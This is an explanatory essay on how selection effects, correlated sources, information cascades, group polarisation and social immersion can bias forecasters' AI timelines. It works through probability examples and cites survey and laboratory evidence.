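# How Selection Effects and Social Immersion Bias Updates to AI Timelines

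## AI timeline forecasts and how the people around a forecaster can bias them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Governments, investors and researchers plan around these forecasts, and forecasters often revise them, sometimes by a decade at a time. They commonly do so after spending time with people who work on AI. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, then spend a weekend at a retreat with AI researchers and come home thinking there is a 50% chance it will arrive within 10.

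The forecaster may well have learned something during the two-day gathering. Some of the people there had used systems that she had not, and one of them may have made an argument she could not answer. But most had come because they already took AI seriously, and she heard the same few points at every meal. What she learned may justify only part of the ten-year change in her timeline.

The size of a change in a forecaster's timeline does not show whether bias caused it. A ten-year change could be a fair response to the news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, from 2060 to 2047.

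### What a timeline contains

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened. An update is a change in the forecast after new evidence or arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a fuller example, from a panel surveyed in April and May of that year. The panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance of it happening by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065. Superforecasters, who have top records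 in tournaments of short-range forecasting questions, gave a median of 2047. Quoting the experts' forecast as "2050" leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century.

The Institute's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Other forecasters use different milestones. Surveys often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in some of them means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in others AI that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay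 off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes a 2016 survey in which Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 for the first question, on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 2116 for the second, on full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as a harder target because it needs economic deployment as well as capability. Grace treated the two questions as two phrasings of one. The 2016 text favours her reading, since its wording was about when such machines "could be built", regardless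 of whether anyone would install them.

So part of the retreat-goer's ten-year shift may come from a change in what she is forecasting. If she arrived thinking of machines that can do every job and left thinking of machines that can do AI research, her median could fall a long way without any change in what she believes about either.

Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement between forecasts, though. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The Institute's experts had considered a broadly similar milestone six months earlier, and multiplying their two medians gives only about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of that gap reflects evidence that came out in between. But Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations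 and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### Why so much rests on judgement

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether she was right and has thousands of similar days to learn from. AGI forecasters have neither advantage. AGI's arrival is a one-time event that had not happened when Sarma and colleagues wrote, so they had no resolved forecasts of it to cite. They warn that a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vaguely defined ones.

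Formal models help by making people write their assumptions down, but people still use judgement to choose the inputs. The best known is Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, then projected when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological inputs can shift the forecast by decades. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, the model's premises were impressively correct, but the date it predicted was still about twenty years too late.

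A forecaster will not learn for years whether her AI timeline was a good one, so she has little to weigh against the opinions of the people around her. This makes social immersion important, meaning a period of close contact with a group that largely shares one view. It can happen at a conference, on a retreat or through living in a city full of AI companies.

### Selection, contact and shared feeling

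The mix of people around a forecaster can influence them before anyone speaks. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters which people or arguments a forecaster meets. For example, a retreat on the dangers of AI attracts people who already expect powerful AI soon, so a show of hands there will give earlier dates than a poll of computer scientists at large. Forecasters who allow for the filter are not misled by it, but those who treat the filtered sample as random make a mistake called selection neglect.

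Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy recognized the problem in his own case in 2016. He wrote that the technical advisers he had consulted most on AI were close friends, that they "do not constitute a representative sample of researchers", and that relying on them too heavily carried risks (quoted by a participant in the forum discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*). Though unrepresentative, they were also unusually well placed to know about AI, and two of the three he named, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found the AI company Anthropic.

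Selection can also bias surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, worried that people who thought high-level machine intelligence was unlikely or a confused idea would not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused because he considered even drawing up such a questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They then sent personal emails pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Three replied, and all three gave dates earlier than their group's mean, although skeptics would be expected to give later ones. Three replies are too few to dismiss the worry, and people as hostile as Dreyfus are presumably the least likely to answer a second email.

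People who spend time together influence each other's views through persuasion, conformity and repetition. If five people at a retreat each explain that computing power is growing fast enough to bring AGI within the decade, it feels like five confirmations, even if all five took the point from one essay. Treating sources with a common origin as independent is called correlation neglect. Information cascades produce such sources. People adopt views that others have stated and pass them on, until many people share a view but add little independent evidence for it. Discussion among like-minded people can also leave a group with a more extreme version of its original view, which psychologists call group polarisation.

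Sarma and colleagues warn that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. The views people share in these networks can also differ from the explicit models built there. A commenter in *Enough about AI timelines* remarks that timeline models sometimes imply later dates than the "vibes" at AI companies and Bay Area house parties.

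A group's emotions and its members' personal interests can also bias forecasts. Someone who has just given up a career to work on AI safety has a reason, apart from the evidence, to believe that the matter is urgent. Enthusiasm, dread, and belonging to a community whose members see themselves as having noticed early can have the same effect. Money may matter too. The firms that spend the most on AI are often the ones that announce the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues call this circular, because the forecasts justify the spending and observers then cite the spending as support for the forecasts.

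People's feelings can also distort what they report about their own experience. In a randomised trial by the evaluation group METR, which Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers using the AI tools of early 2025 took 19% longer on their tasks but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the result is still relevant to a weekend of conversation, where much of what a visitor hears is people's sense of how much AI is helping them.

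In practice these influences mix. Someone who repeats an argument at dinner is there partly because of selection, and their job may depend on the conclusion. Distinguishing the influences is still useful because they need different corrections. For example, asking who stayed away helps a forecaster correct for selection, but not for the group's mood.

### Telling bias from information

Bias here means the part of an update that would have occurred whether or not the claim was true. If AGI were in fact far off, the organisers of the weekend would still have invited believers, and the believers would still have been eloquent. If the forecaster would have come home with a median of 14 years in that case too, six years of her ten-year update are bias. The other four came from something that depended on how close AGI is, such as a demonstration that would have failed if the technology were weaker.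 No one can run this comparison, so any such split is a guess, but she can still ask of each thing she heard whether she would have heard it even if AGI were far off.

Bias in this sense is a fault in how someone reached a forecast, so a biased forecast can still be right. Someone who predicts an early date purely out of excitement may be closer to the truth than someone who forecasts carefully.

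The forecaster heard some things from insiders that she could not have heard elsewhere. People inside AI companies see results before publication and use the newest systems first. Sarma and colleagues say that the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belongs to the companies. An outsider who ignores what insiders say therefore loses useful evidence. But Sarma and colleagues also say that much of the existing evidence is self-reported by researchers who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

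The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is an example of a large update from inside evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such an AI would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of this happening by the end of 2028.

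These forecasters are immersed in the AI world, and they updated in the direction their reputation would suggest. Yet most of the update seems to be a response to evidence. METR's estimate could have come out low, and probably would have if Anthropic had not sped up. Kokotajlo had also moved his forecast later, from about 2027 to about 2030, when events fell short of his expectations in late 2025. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which is wide enough that the people around a forecaster could still influence how they interpret it.

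Being around other people can also prompt a forecaster to rethink her timeline, and she may then update without new facts or social pressure. After forecasts of general AI on Metaculus moved sharply earlier in the spring of 2022, Kokotajlo, quoted by Alexander, suggested that striking events prompt people to revisit and discuss their timelines, and that this rethinking causes much of the change. He said his own timeline had shortened after he took a job at OpenAI mostly because he sat down and built models again. The retreat may have prompted our forecaster to rethink hers in the same way. An update from such rethinking is justified as long as the rethinking could have either lengthened or shortened her timeline, which is less certain if all the arguments she considered came from that one weekend.

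A filter that selects people for their beliefs can also select for knowledge. One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold draw their users disproportionately from circles worried about AI and from people who work in it, and so is unsurprised that their AI forecasts might beat those of superforecasters. Forecasters therefore find it useful to track both their own impression, which is based on their own reading of the evidence, and their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others think. When someone reports only the all-things-considered view and others fold it into theirs, a few opinions look like many.

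### Bias towards later dates

Social immersion can also bias timelines toward later dates. A forecaster who skips the retreat and spends the weekend with colleagues who find talk of AGI embarrassing may come home with a later date just because of the company she kept.

Wanting to seem respectable can push forecasters towards later dates, which then reflect their audience more than the prospects for AI. Alexander describes "Platt's Law", the observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to fall about 30 years after they are made. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody asks which line of research will get there, and the forecaster's career will probably be over by then.

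People may also hide forecasts of early dates. A participant in the Open Philanthropy discussion recalls a private talk in 2018 whose hosts took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about when computers might have conscious experience, experts in AI research and policy guessed, on average, that their own group's median probability on a timing question would be 32%, but it was 50%. Perhaps pressure not to voice short timelines had made them seem rarer than they were, or perhaps the survey had attracted people with short timelines and the respondents failed to allow for it. The 18-point gap fits either explanation, and the two imply opposite corrections.

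Alexander complains that people on each side assume only the other side is biased. The uncertainty is real and runs in both directions, but each side uses it in only one. Some argue that forecasters fall for hype, so AI must come later than they say, while others argue that forecasters cling to the status quo, so it must come sooner. Someone who hears where our forecaster spent her weekend and moves her estimate straight back to 20 years is making the same mistake.

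## The arithmetic of learning from a selected group

The forecaster from the retreat can use elementary probability to work out how far to move back from 10 years towards her original 20. The answer depends on things she can at least guess, such as how the organisers chose the guests and how many guests had read the same essay.

### What a filter does to an average

Suppose that AI experts' medians follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of experts give a median between 10 and 30 years. Suppose also that only experts with a median below some cutoff come to the retreat. If μ is the mean for all experts, σ the standard deviation and c the cutoff, the average in the room is

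μ − σ × φ(α)/Φ(α), with α = (c − μ)/σ.

Here α is the distance from the mean to the cutoff in standard deviations, φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and Φ(α) is the share of the curve to its left, which is also the share of experts who would come. For a cutoff of 20 years, α is 0, the height is 0.40 and the share is 0.50. Their ratio is 0.80, so the room's average is 20 − 8 = 12 years. For a cutoff of 15 years, α is −0.5, the ratio rises to 1.14 and the average falls to 8.6 years. (A true bell curve puts about 2% of experts below zero years, which makes no sense for a forecast. Leaving them out raises the two averages to 12.8 and 9.6.)

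So if the more sceptical half of the profession stays away from a retreat, the average forecast there is eight years earlier than the profession's, even if every guest answers honestly. A seminar attended only by the sceptical half would average 28 years.

Few gatherings have a cutoff, but people with short timelines are more eager to attend, and this softer filter lowers the average almost as much. Suppose an expert's chance of attending halves with every ten years added to her median timeline. If experts' medians follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, this filter lowers their average by kσ², where k is the rate at which attendance declines, here 0.069 per year. The reduction is 6.9 years, so the attendees' medians average about 13 years.

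She can infer the profession's average from the room's only if she knows the filter. She would see an average of 12 years in the room if experts as a whole averaged 12 and anyone might come, if they averaged 20 with a cutoff at 20, or if they averaged 30 with a cutoff near 17. These cases look much the same from inside the room. Turnout would help her tell them apart, because half of all experts would qualify in the 20-year case and only about a tenth in the 30-year case, but guests rarely hear how many people declined.

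The calculation also assumes that people's reasons for coming have nothing to do with what they know. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, applies the same idea to whole careers. People who are optimistic about AI for unrelated reasons are more likely to enter the field, so experts should forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed. In one collection of published predictions, people working on AGI were around two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. But AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation, and treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for. A forecaster who corrects for the whole gap may therefore overcorrect.

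### Nine believers out of ten

Now suppose our forecaster asks for a show of hands, and nine of the ten people at her table have short timelines. She wants to know how common that view is among experts in general, and is considering two hypotheses, that 60% of them hold it or that 30% do.

To find how strongly the show of hands favours 60% over 30%, she calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing its probability under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second. If the ten were a random sample, the chance of exactly nine believers would be 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or 4.0%, under the 60% hypothesis and 10 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7, or 0.014%, under the 30% hypothesis. The ratio would be about 290. If she had thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now be 99.7% sure of the higher figure.

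But if the organisers always give nine places in ten to people with short timelines, whatever the rest of the profession thinks, she is equally likely to see nine hands under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she should stay at 50%.

Most gatherings are somewhere in between. If short-timeline experts are six times as likely to attend as other experts, they will make up 90% of the room when 60% of experts share their view and 72% when only 30% do. If nine out of ten attendees then raise their hands for short timelines, the likelihood ratio favoring 60% over 30% is 2.7. That is some evidence, but far weaker than the ratio of 290 that the same show of hands would give in a random sample of experts.

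| How the room filled | Believers in the room if 60% of experts believe | Believers in the room if 30% do | Likelihood ratio for nine hands in ten | Belief in the 60% hypothesis, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 30% | 293 | 99.7% |
| Believers 6 times as likely to come | 90% | 72% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Nine places in ten always go to believers | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Believers 20 times as likely to come | 97% | 90% | 0.6 | 38% |

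The bottom row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. With a filter that strong, if 60% of experts have short timelines, she should expect almost everyone at the table to have them. Even one sceptic at the table is then mild evidence that sceptics are common outside it.

Even a ratio of 290 would be evidence only about what experts believe. She would still have to decide how well their beliefs predict the date of AGI, which is a harder question.

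### Twenty voices and one essay

Over the weekend she talks to 20 people. Suppose each person's forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 10 years. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the 20 forecasts has a standard error of 10/√20, or about 2.2 years.

If the errors are correlated, they cancel less. Let n be the number of people, and let the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. When she adds up the forecasts, the variance of the total is nσ² from the individuals plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent voices would have a variance of σ²/m, so the n correlated voices are worth

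n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 voices and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. A correlation of 0.5 is what she would get if half the variance in everyone's error came from one essay that they had all read. More conversations would hardly help, because as n grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 2. A thousand guests who had all read the essay would be worth slightly less than two strangers who had formed their views separately.

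Suppose her own forecast is 20 years, the guests' forecasts average 12, and hers is about as reliable as any one of theirs. If she counts the guests as 20 independent opinions, her forecast drops to 12.4 years, but if she counts them as 1.9, it drops only to 14.8. Neither figure includes a correction for who came.

Correlation can push an estimate too far in either direction. If the essay had argued that AGI was far off, the same mistake would have made her estimate too late. Someone who repeats the mistake in many different groups may be right on average but still update too far each time.

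Repetition inside a group can also decide whose opinion prevails. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, an error called persuasion bias. They exchange opinions repeatedly, each time averaging what they have just heard as if it were all new. A person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate.

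Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, calculated how much weight each person's starting information ends up with in two groups of four. In the first group, people sit in a circle and each exchanges views with both neighbours. Each person's information ends up with a weight of 25%, so repetition does no harm. In the second group, everyone listens to person 1, while only person 3 listens to person 2. The weights for persons 1 to 4 are 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Persons 3 and 4 have two listeners each, but person 4 has nearly twice the influence because one of person 4's listeners is person 1, who passes the view on to everybody.

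If three of the four people start with timelines of 20 years and one has seen something that suggests 8, proper pooling gives 17 years, whichever person has the short timeline. With persuasion bias, the group settles on 15.4 years if that person is person 1 and 19.1 if it is person 2. The host of a retreat, or the author of the essay, is in roughly person 1's position.

To test this, Brandts and colleagues put participants into groups of four, gave each a noisy private clue to an unknown number, and had them exchange estimates for 16 rounds, with payment for accuracy. Estimates moved towards equal weights in the circle and towards the predicted unequal weights in the lopsided group, where the actual weights came close to the predicted ones with practice. *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), an earlier experiment, had found that influence also depends on listening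 to many people. Brandts and colleagues reran that study's lopsided network and got results that fitted the simpler model. Both studies found that connections affect a person's influence, but they disagree about exactly which connections do.

According to *A Model of Persuasion* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three economists, people who overweight the opinions they happen to hear act as though they were listening to a representative sample of everyone with useful information.

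### Cascades among sensible people

Unlike persuasion bias, which requires each person to make a mistake, an information cascade can form among people who make none. Abhijit Banerjee published an early model of this kind of herding in 1992, and the simplest version can be explained in a few lines.

Suppose AGI is either near or far, with even odds, and each person has one private piece of evidence that points to the truth two times in three. They give their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The first speaker says "near". The second also says "near", which shows that his evidence points the same way. If it had pointed to "far", the two pieces would have balanced, and the model assumes he would have followed his own. The third speaker now knows of two pieces of evidence for "near". Even if hers points to "far", it is outnumbered two to one,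 so she should still say "near". Everyone after her is in the same position and says the same thing, so the group never learns what evidence anyone after the second speaker had.

Each piece of evidence for "near" doubles the odds. A visitor who hears 20 people say "near" and treats their verdicts as independent would double the odds 20 times and arrive at about a million to one. The correct odds are 4 to 1, because only two of the verdicts carried any information.

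In a cascade of this kind, the first two speakers are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the next pair. So one cascade in five settles on the wrong answer, and adding more speakers doesn't reduce that proportion.

The model is an extreme case, because people at a retreat usually give reasons for their conclusions. Once the third speaker explains her own evidence, the group can use it. The model fits best when people share only their numbers, such as when someone goes around the dinner table asking for medians.

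### Expecting to change one's mind

Some forecasters know before they leave home that they will come back with shorter timelines. That expectation is itself a warning, because of a rule that people call conservation of expected evidence: the average of the forecasts one might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the forecast one holds now. It follows from ordinary probability. If E is some piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, and H the hypothesis that AGI arrives within ten years, then

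P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E).

Suppose our forecaster starts with a 30% probability that AGI arrives within ten years, and the retreat raises it to 50%. If she had thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance of this happening and a 20% chance of coming back unchanged, her expected forecast would have been 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46%. She couldn't coherently expect that while forecasting 30%. A coherent forecaster at 30% can give at most a 60% chance to being at 50% later, and a 60% chance would require the other 40% of cases to leave her certain that AGI was more than ten years away.

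What she should do depends on why she expects to move. If she is confident that the people at the retreat have strong evidence, and can guess roughly what it is, she should move towards 46% now. If she expects to move because she always does after a weekend with enthusiastic people, and would do so whether or not AGI was near, then 30% may be right, and she should plan to discount how she feels on Sunday evening. She may well not know which reason applies, but it is easier to ask before the retreat than afterwards.

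The rule does allow her to expect a small shift in a particular direction. She can be 90% sure of coming home with a forecast of 33%, provided that the other 10% of cases would lower it to 3%, since 0.9 × 33 + 0.1 × 3 = 30. For example, she might be almost sure that the researchers will confirm that progress is continuing, which would raise her forecast slightly. If they told her that it had stalled, her forecast would fall sharply.

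A rational forecast can drift in one direction for a long time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021), which is about how to tell whether changes of mind are rational, gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe makes his victory slightly more likely, and a gaffe ends his chances. Similarly, suppose AGI will arrive on schedule unless researchers hit an obstacle, and they have a 5% chance of hitting one in each of the next ten months. The probability that it arrives on schedule is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After one month without an obstacle it will be 63%, so a forecaster can be 95% sure today that her estimate will rise next month. A run of small updates towards earlier arrival therefore doesn't prove bias, provided the forecaster can name the news that would have sharply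 lengthened her timelines.

The rule applies to probabilities and to the average date, but not to the median. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to AGI in 10 years and a 60% chance to AGI in 50, so her median is 50 years. If a briefing tomorrow will settle which it is, her median has a 40% chance of dropping to 10 and a 60% chance of staying at 50, so its expected value is 34. She can coherently expect her median to fall by 16 years on average. To check herself, she should ask whether she expects her probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040, to rise.

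### A forecast that swings back and forth

Someone who alternates between different groups may also update too much. Her probability might be 60% after a retreat, 30% after a month with sceptical colleagues, and 60% again after the next retreat. None of these changes is absurd by itself, but together they seem to add up to more movement than what she has learned justifies.

Augenblick and Rabin turned this intuition into a test that needs only the forecasts, without any view on what the evidence was worth. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. It is greatest at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. For a forecaster who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence she receives. Here is the calculation for a forecast that goes 0.3, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6:

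| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.21 − 0.24 = −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.30 |

The equality follows from conservation of expected evidence. For a step from p to q, the excess simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster's expected value for q is p, so the excess is zero on average.

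A correct updater who starts at 0.3 would expect total movement of 0.21 by the time the question resolves. This forecaster has moved 0.27 in three steps and is now less certain than when she began. That is suspicious, but a correct updater can also move this much by chance, and three swings are far too few to show that she is updating incorrectly. Augenblick and Rabin proved two general limits on total movement. Under the tighter one, a correct updater who starts at 0.3 has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5, which would take 28 swings of this size. They consider their limits conservative. In practice, the test needs many forecasts pooled together.

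They had such a collection, from more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20% greater than the fall in their uncertainty. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so overreacting seems to be partly a personal habit. No comparable collection of short, resolved questions exists for AGI timelines, but a forecaster could apply the test to her own record on smaller questions about AI.

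The test misses some biases. It measures a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so it can't detect a bias in a step that starts at exactly 50%. If a group pushes someone steadily from 60% to 90%, the test would register too little movement for the confidence gained, but Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at catching drift towards one answer. The test also works only on probabilities. If a forecaster's expected date jumps back and forth by decades, we can't tell whether she made a mistake without knowing how uncertain she was, because a small change in the chance of a very late date moves the average a long way.

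Forecasters can also update too little. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If forecasters do the same, they will update too much on a weekend's conversation and too little on a striking measurement, and one person could make both errors in the same month.

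### Selection neglect and correlation neglect in the laboratory

In principle, people could make all these corrections in their heads. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke tested whether they do so with a filtered sample. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants were paid for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her every remaining number on the same side of 100 as her guess, and added numbers from the other side only to make up a minimum of three.

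Participants knew the rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that any missing number was below 100 and that the missing numbers averaged 70. A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one, so it had the same information without having to think about what was missing.

In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were missing, and counting each as 70 lowers the average to 110. The control group's mean estimate was 109.8, while the group with missing numbers had a mean estimate of 119.4, so it corrected for about half of the 20-point error.

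Enke measured neglect on a scale where 0 is the right answer and 1 is a plain average of the visible numbers. Across all eight tasks, the 74 people with the filtered sample scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. These group figures are a little misleading about individuals, because when Enke classified people by their most typical answer, 60% were either exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely. Practice with feedback made no difference.

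People seem to neglect the missing numbers because those numbers never come to mind. They still ignored them when the computer left numbers out at random, which gave them no filter to reason about, and an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. The neglect was also worse when the sums were harder, even though the missing numbers were equally easy to work out. A forecaster who is concentrating on following an argument about training runs over dinner may overlook missing evidence for the same reason.

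A more recent experiment, *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), used a setting closer to learning from colleagues. Participants in an investment game learned from other people's outcomes and again showed strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other people were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors take on only the better projects, which makes the observed results more flattering.

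The main evidence on correlated sources comes from Enke and Zimmermann (2019), *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of an unknown number. Participants saw computer A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged computer A's estimate with that of one other computer. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. To get the right answer, they had to recover the original estimates and average those, which gives 7.75. Averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, because computer A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. A control group saw the four original estimates.

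On a scale from 0 for the right answer to 1 for complete neglect of the correlation, the median participant with correlated reports scored 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group. When the stakes were three times as high, the scores were 0.65 and 0.02, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Each of these four groups had 47 people. In a simpler version of the task, the median score with correlated reports was 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants could do the calculations but approached the problem wrongly once it became moderately complex.

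In the 2013 working paper, participants also double-counted in a less abstract task, estimating German economic growth from two newspaper articles whose forecasts overlapped. In an experimental market where all the traders received correlated reports, their mistakes didn't cancel out. Prices were too high or too low, depending on whether the over-counted estimate was high or low.

The same paper notes that treating everyone's opinion as independent could explain group polarisation, and connects its results with a model of herding by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin. In their model, each person assumes that everyone who spoke earlier was reporting only private evidence, and so counts the first speakers' evidence many times over. They herd even where fully rational people never would.

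It is unclear how well these numbers apply to AI forecasters. The participants in the correlation experiments were mostly students, and people who forecast for a living may be better at spotting a shared source. But the participants were given a written explanation of who had talked to whom. Guests at a retreat get no such explanation, and may not remember where they picked up an argument.

### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

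All these discounts apply to the weight our forecaster gives to the fact that someone believes something, not to arguments she can check herself. If a guest tells her that the computing power used to train AI systems has grown by a certain factor each year, she can look up the figures. Once she has, it no longer matters that he came because he already believed in short timelines, or that four other people told her the same thing. AI Impacts makes a similar exception for predictions from explicit procedures that others can verify are free of the bias. It adds that AI predictions appear to depend heavily on personal judgement.

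But the guests also chose which arguments to look for. Suppose ten sound considerations bear on when AGI will arrive, five favoring an early date and five a late one, and each independently doubles the odds in its direction. Someone who knew all ten would end up where she began. The guests have spent years thinking about why AGI might come soon, and they know all five reasons for an early date but only one for a late date. Our forecaster checks these six arguments, finds them all sound, and shifts her odds toward an early date by a factor of 2⁵/2, or 16. She is badly wrong about the overall balance of arguments, even though she checked every one she heard. Participants in Enke's experiment were in the same position, since every number they saw was genuine.

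None of this requires bad faith, though bad faith is possible. *Strategic Argumentation*, an economics paper about persuasion when lying is impossible, gives the example of an academic author who would never fabricate results but can still present them selectively. At a retreat, the selection may be entirely innocent, because people look hardest for arguments on the questions that interest them, and someone who found a good reason to expect AGI in 2070 has probably gone to work on something else.

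How much the missing arguments matter depends on what the forecaster has checked. If she has seen a system do a job that she thought was decades away, no argument from an absent sceptic could change the fact that it did the job. Missing arguments matter more for an extrapolation, because she can confirm every point on the graph and still not know why the trend might change if the people who could have told her weren't there.

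## Experiments on group discussion and forecasting accuracy

The calculations so far treat the guests' views as fixed. Real guests also change one another's minds, so their average predicted date may be earlier on Sunday than on Friday even though nobody has joined or left. Psychologists have studied shifts like this since 1961. Most of the early experiments used questions with no correct answer. Later ones asked for numerical estimates, which are closer to a timeline and let experimenters check whether discussion made anyone more accurate.

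### How like-minded groups become more extreme

James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, ran the first of these experiments in 1961. The research that followed used short stories about someone facing a risky choice. In one, an electrical engineer with a secure job gets an offer from a new company that may fail. Participants marked the lowest chance of the company surviving, from one in ten to nine in ten, at which they would advise him to accept. They answered alone, discussed the story in a group, and answered again. Groups accepted more risk than their members had accepted on average, which surprised psychologists, who expected groups to settle near the middle. The members' own answers shifted too, and researchers still found the shift when they asked again two to six weeks later.

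Psychologists called this the "risky shift", but later dropped the name because discussing some of the stories reliably made groups more cautious. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion also strengthens attitudes. They had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, whom the students tended to like, and Americans, whom they tended to dislike, and both attitudes grew stronger. Moscovici and Zavalloni called the general effect group polarisation. According to EBSCO's summary, they found it likely whenever participants feel personally involved in the subject, as people who have changed careers because of AI presumably do.

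Whether discussion shortens or lengthens a group's timelines depends on where the group starts. If it shortens the average timeline among believers from 12 years to 10, it should also lengthen the average among sceptics who start at 28 years.

Psychologists have two main explanations. The first is that people hear new arguments. Each member arrives knowing some of the arguments on both sides, but most of those raised in discussion favour the side the group already leans towards. The second is social comparison. People want to look at least as committed as their peers to whatever the group values, so they find out where the others stand and go slightly further.

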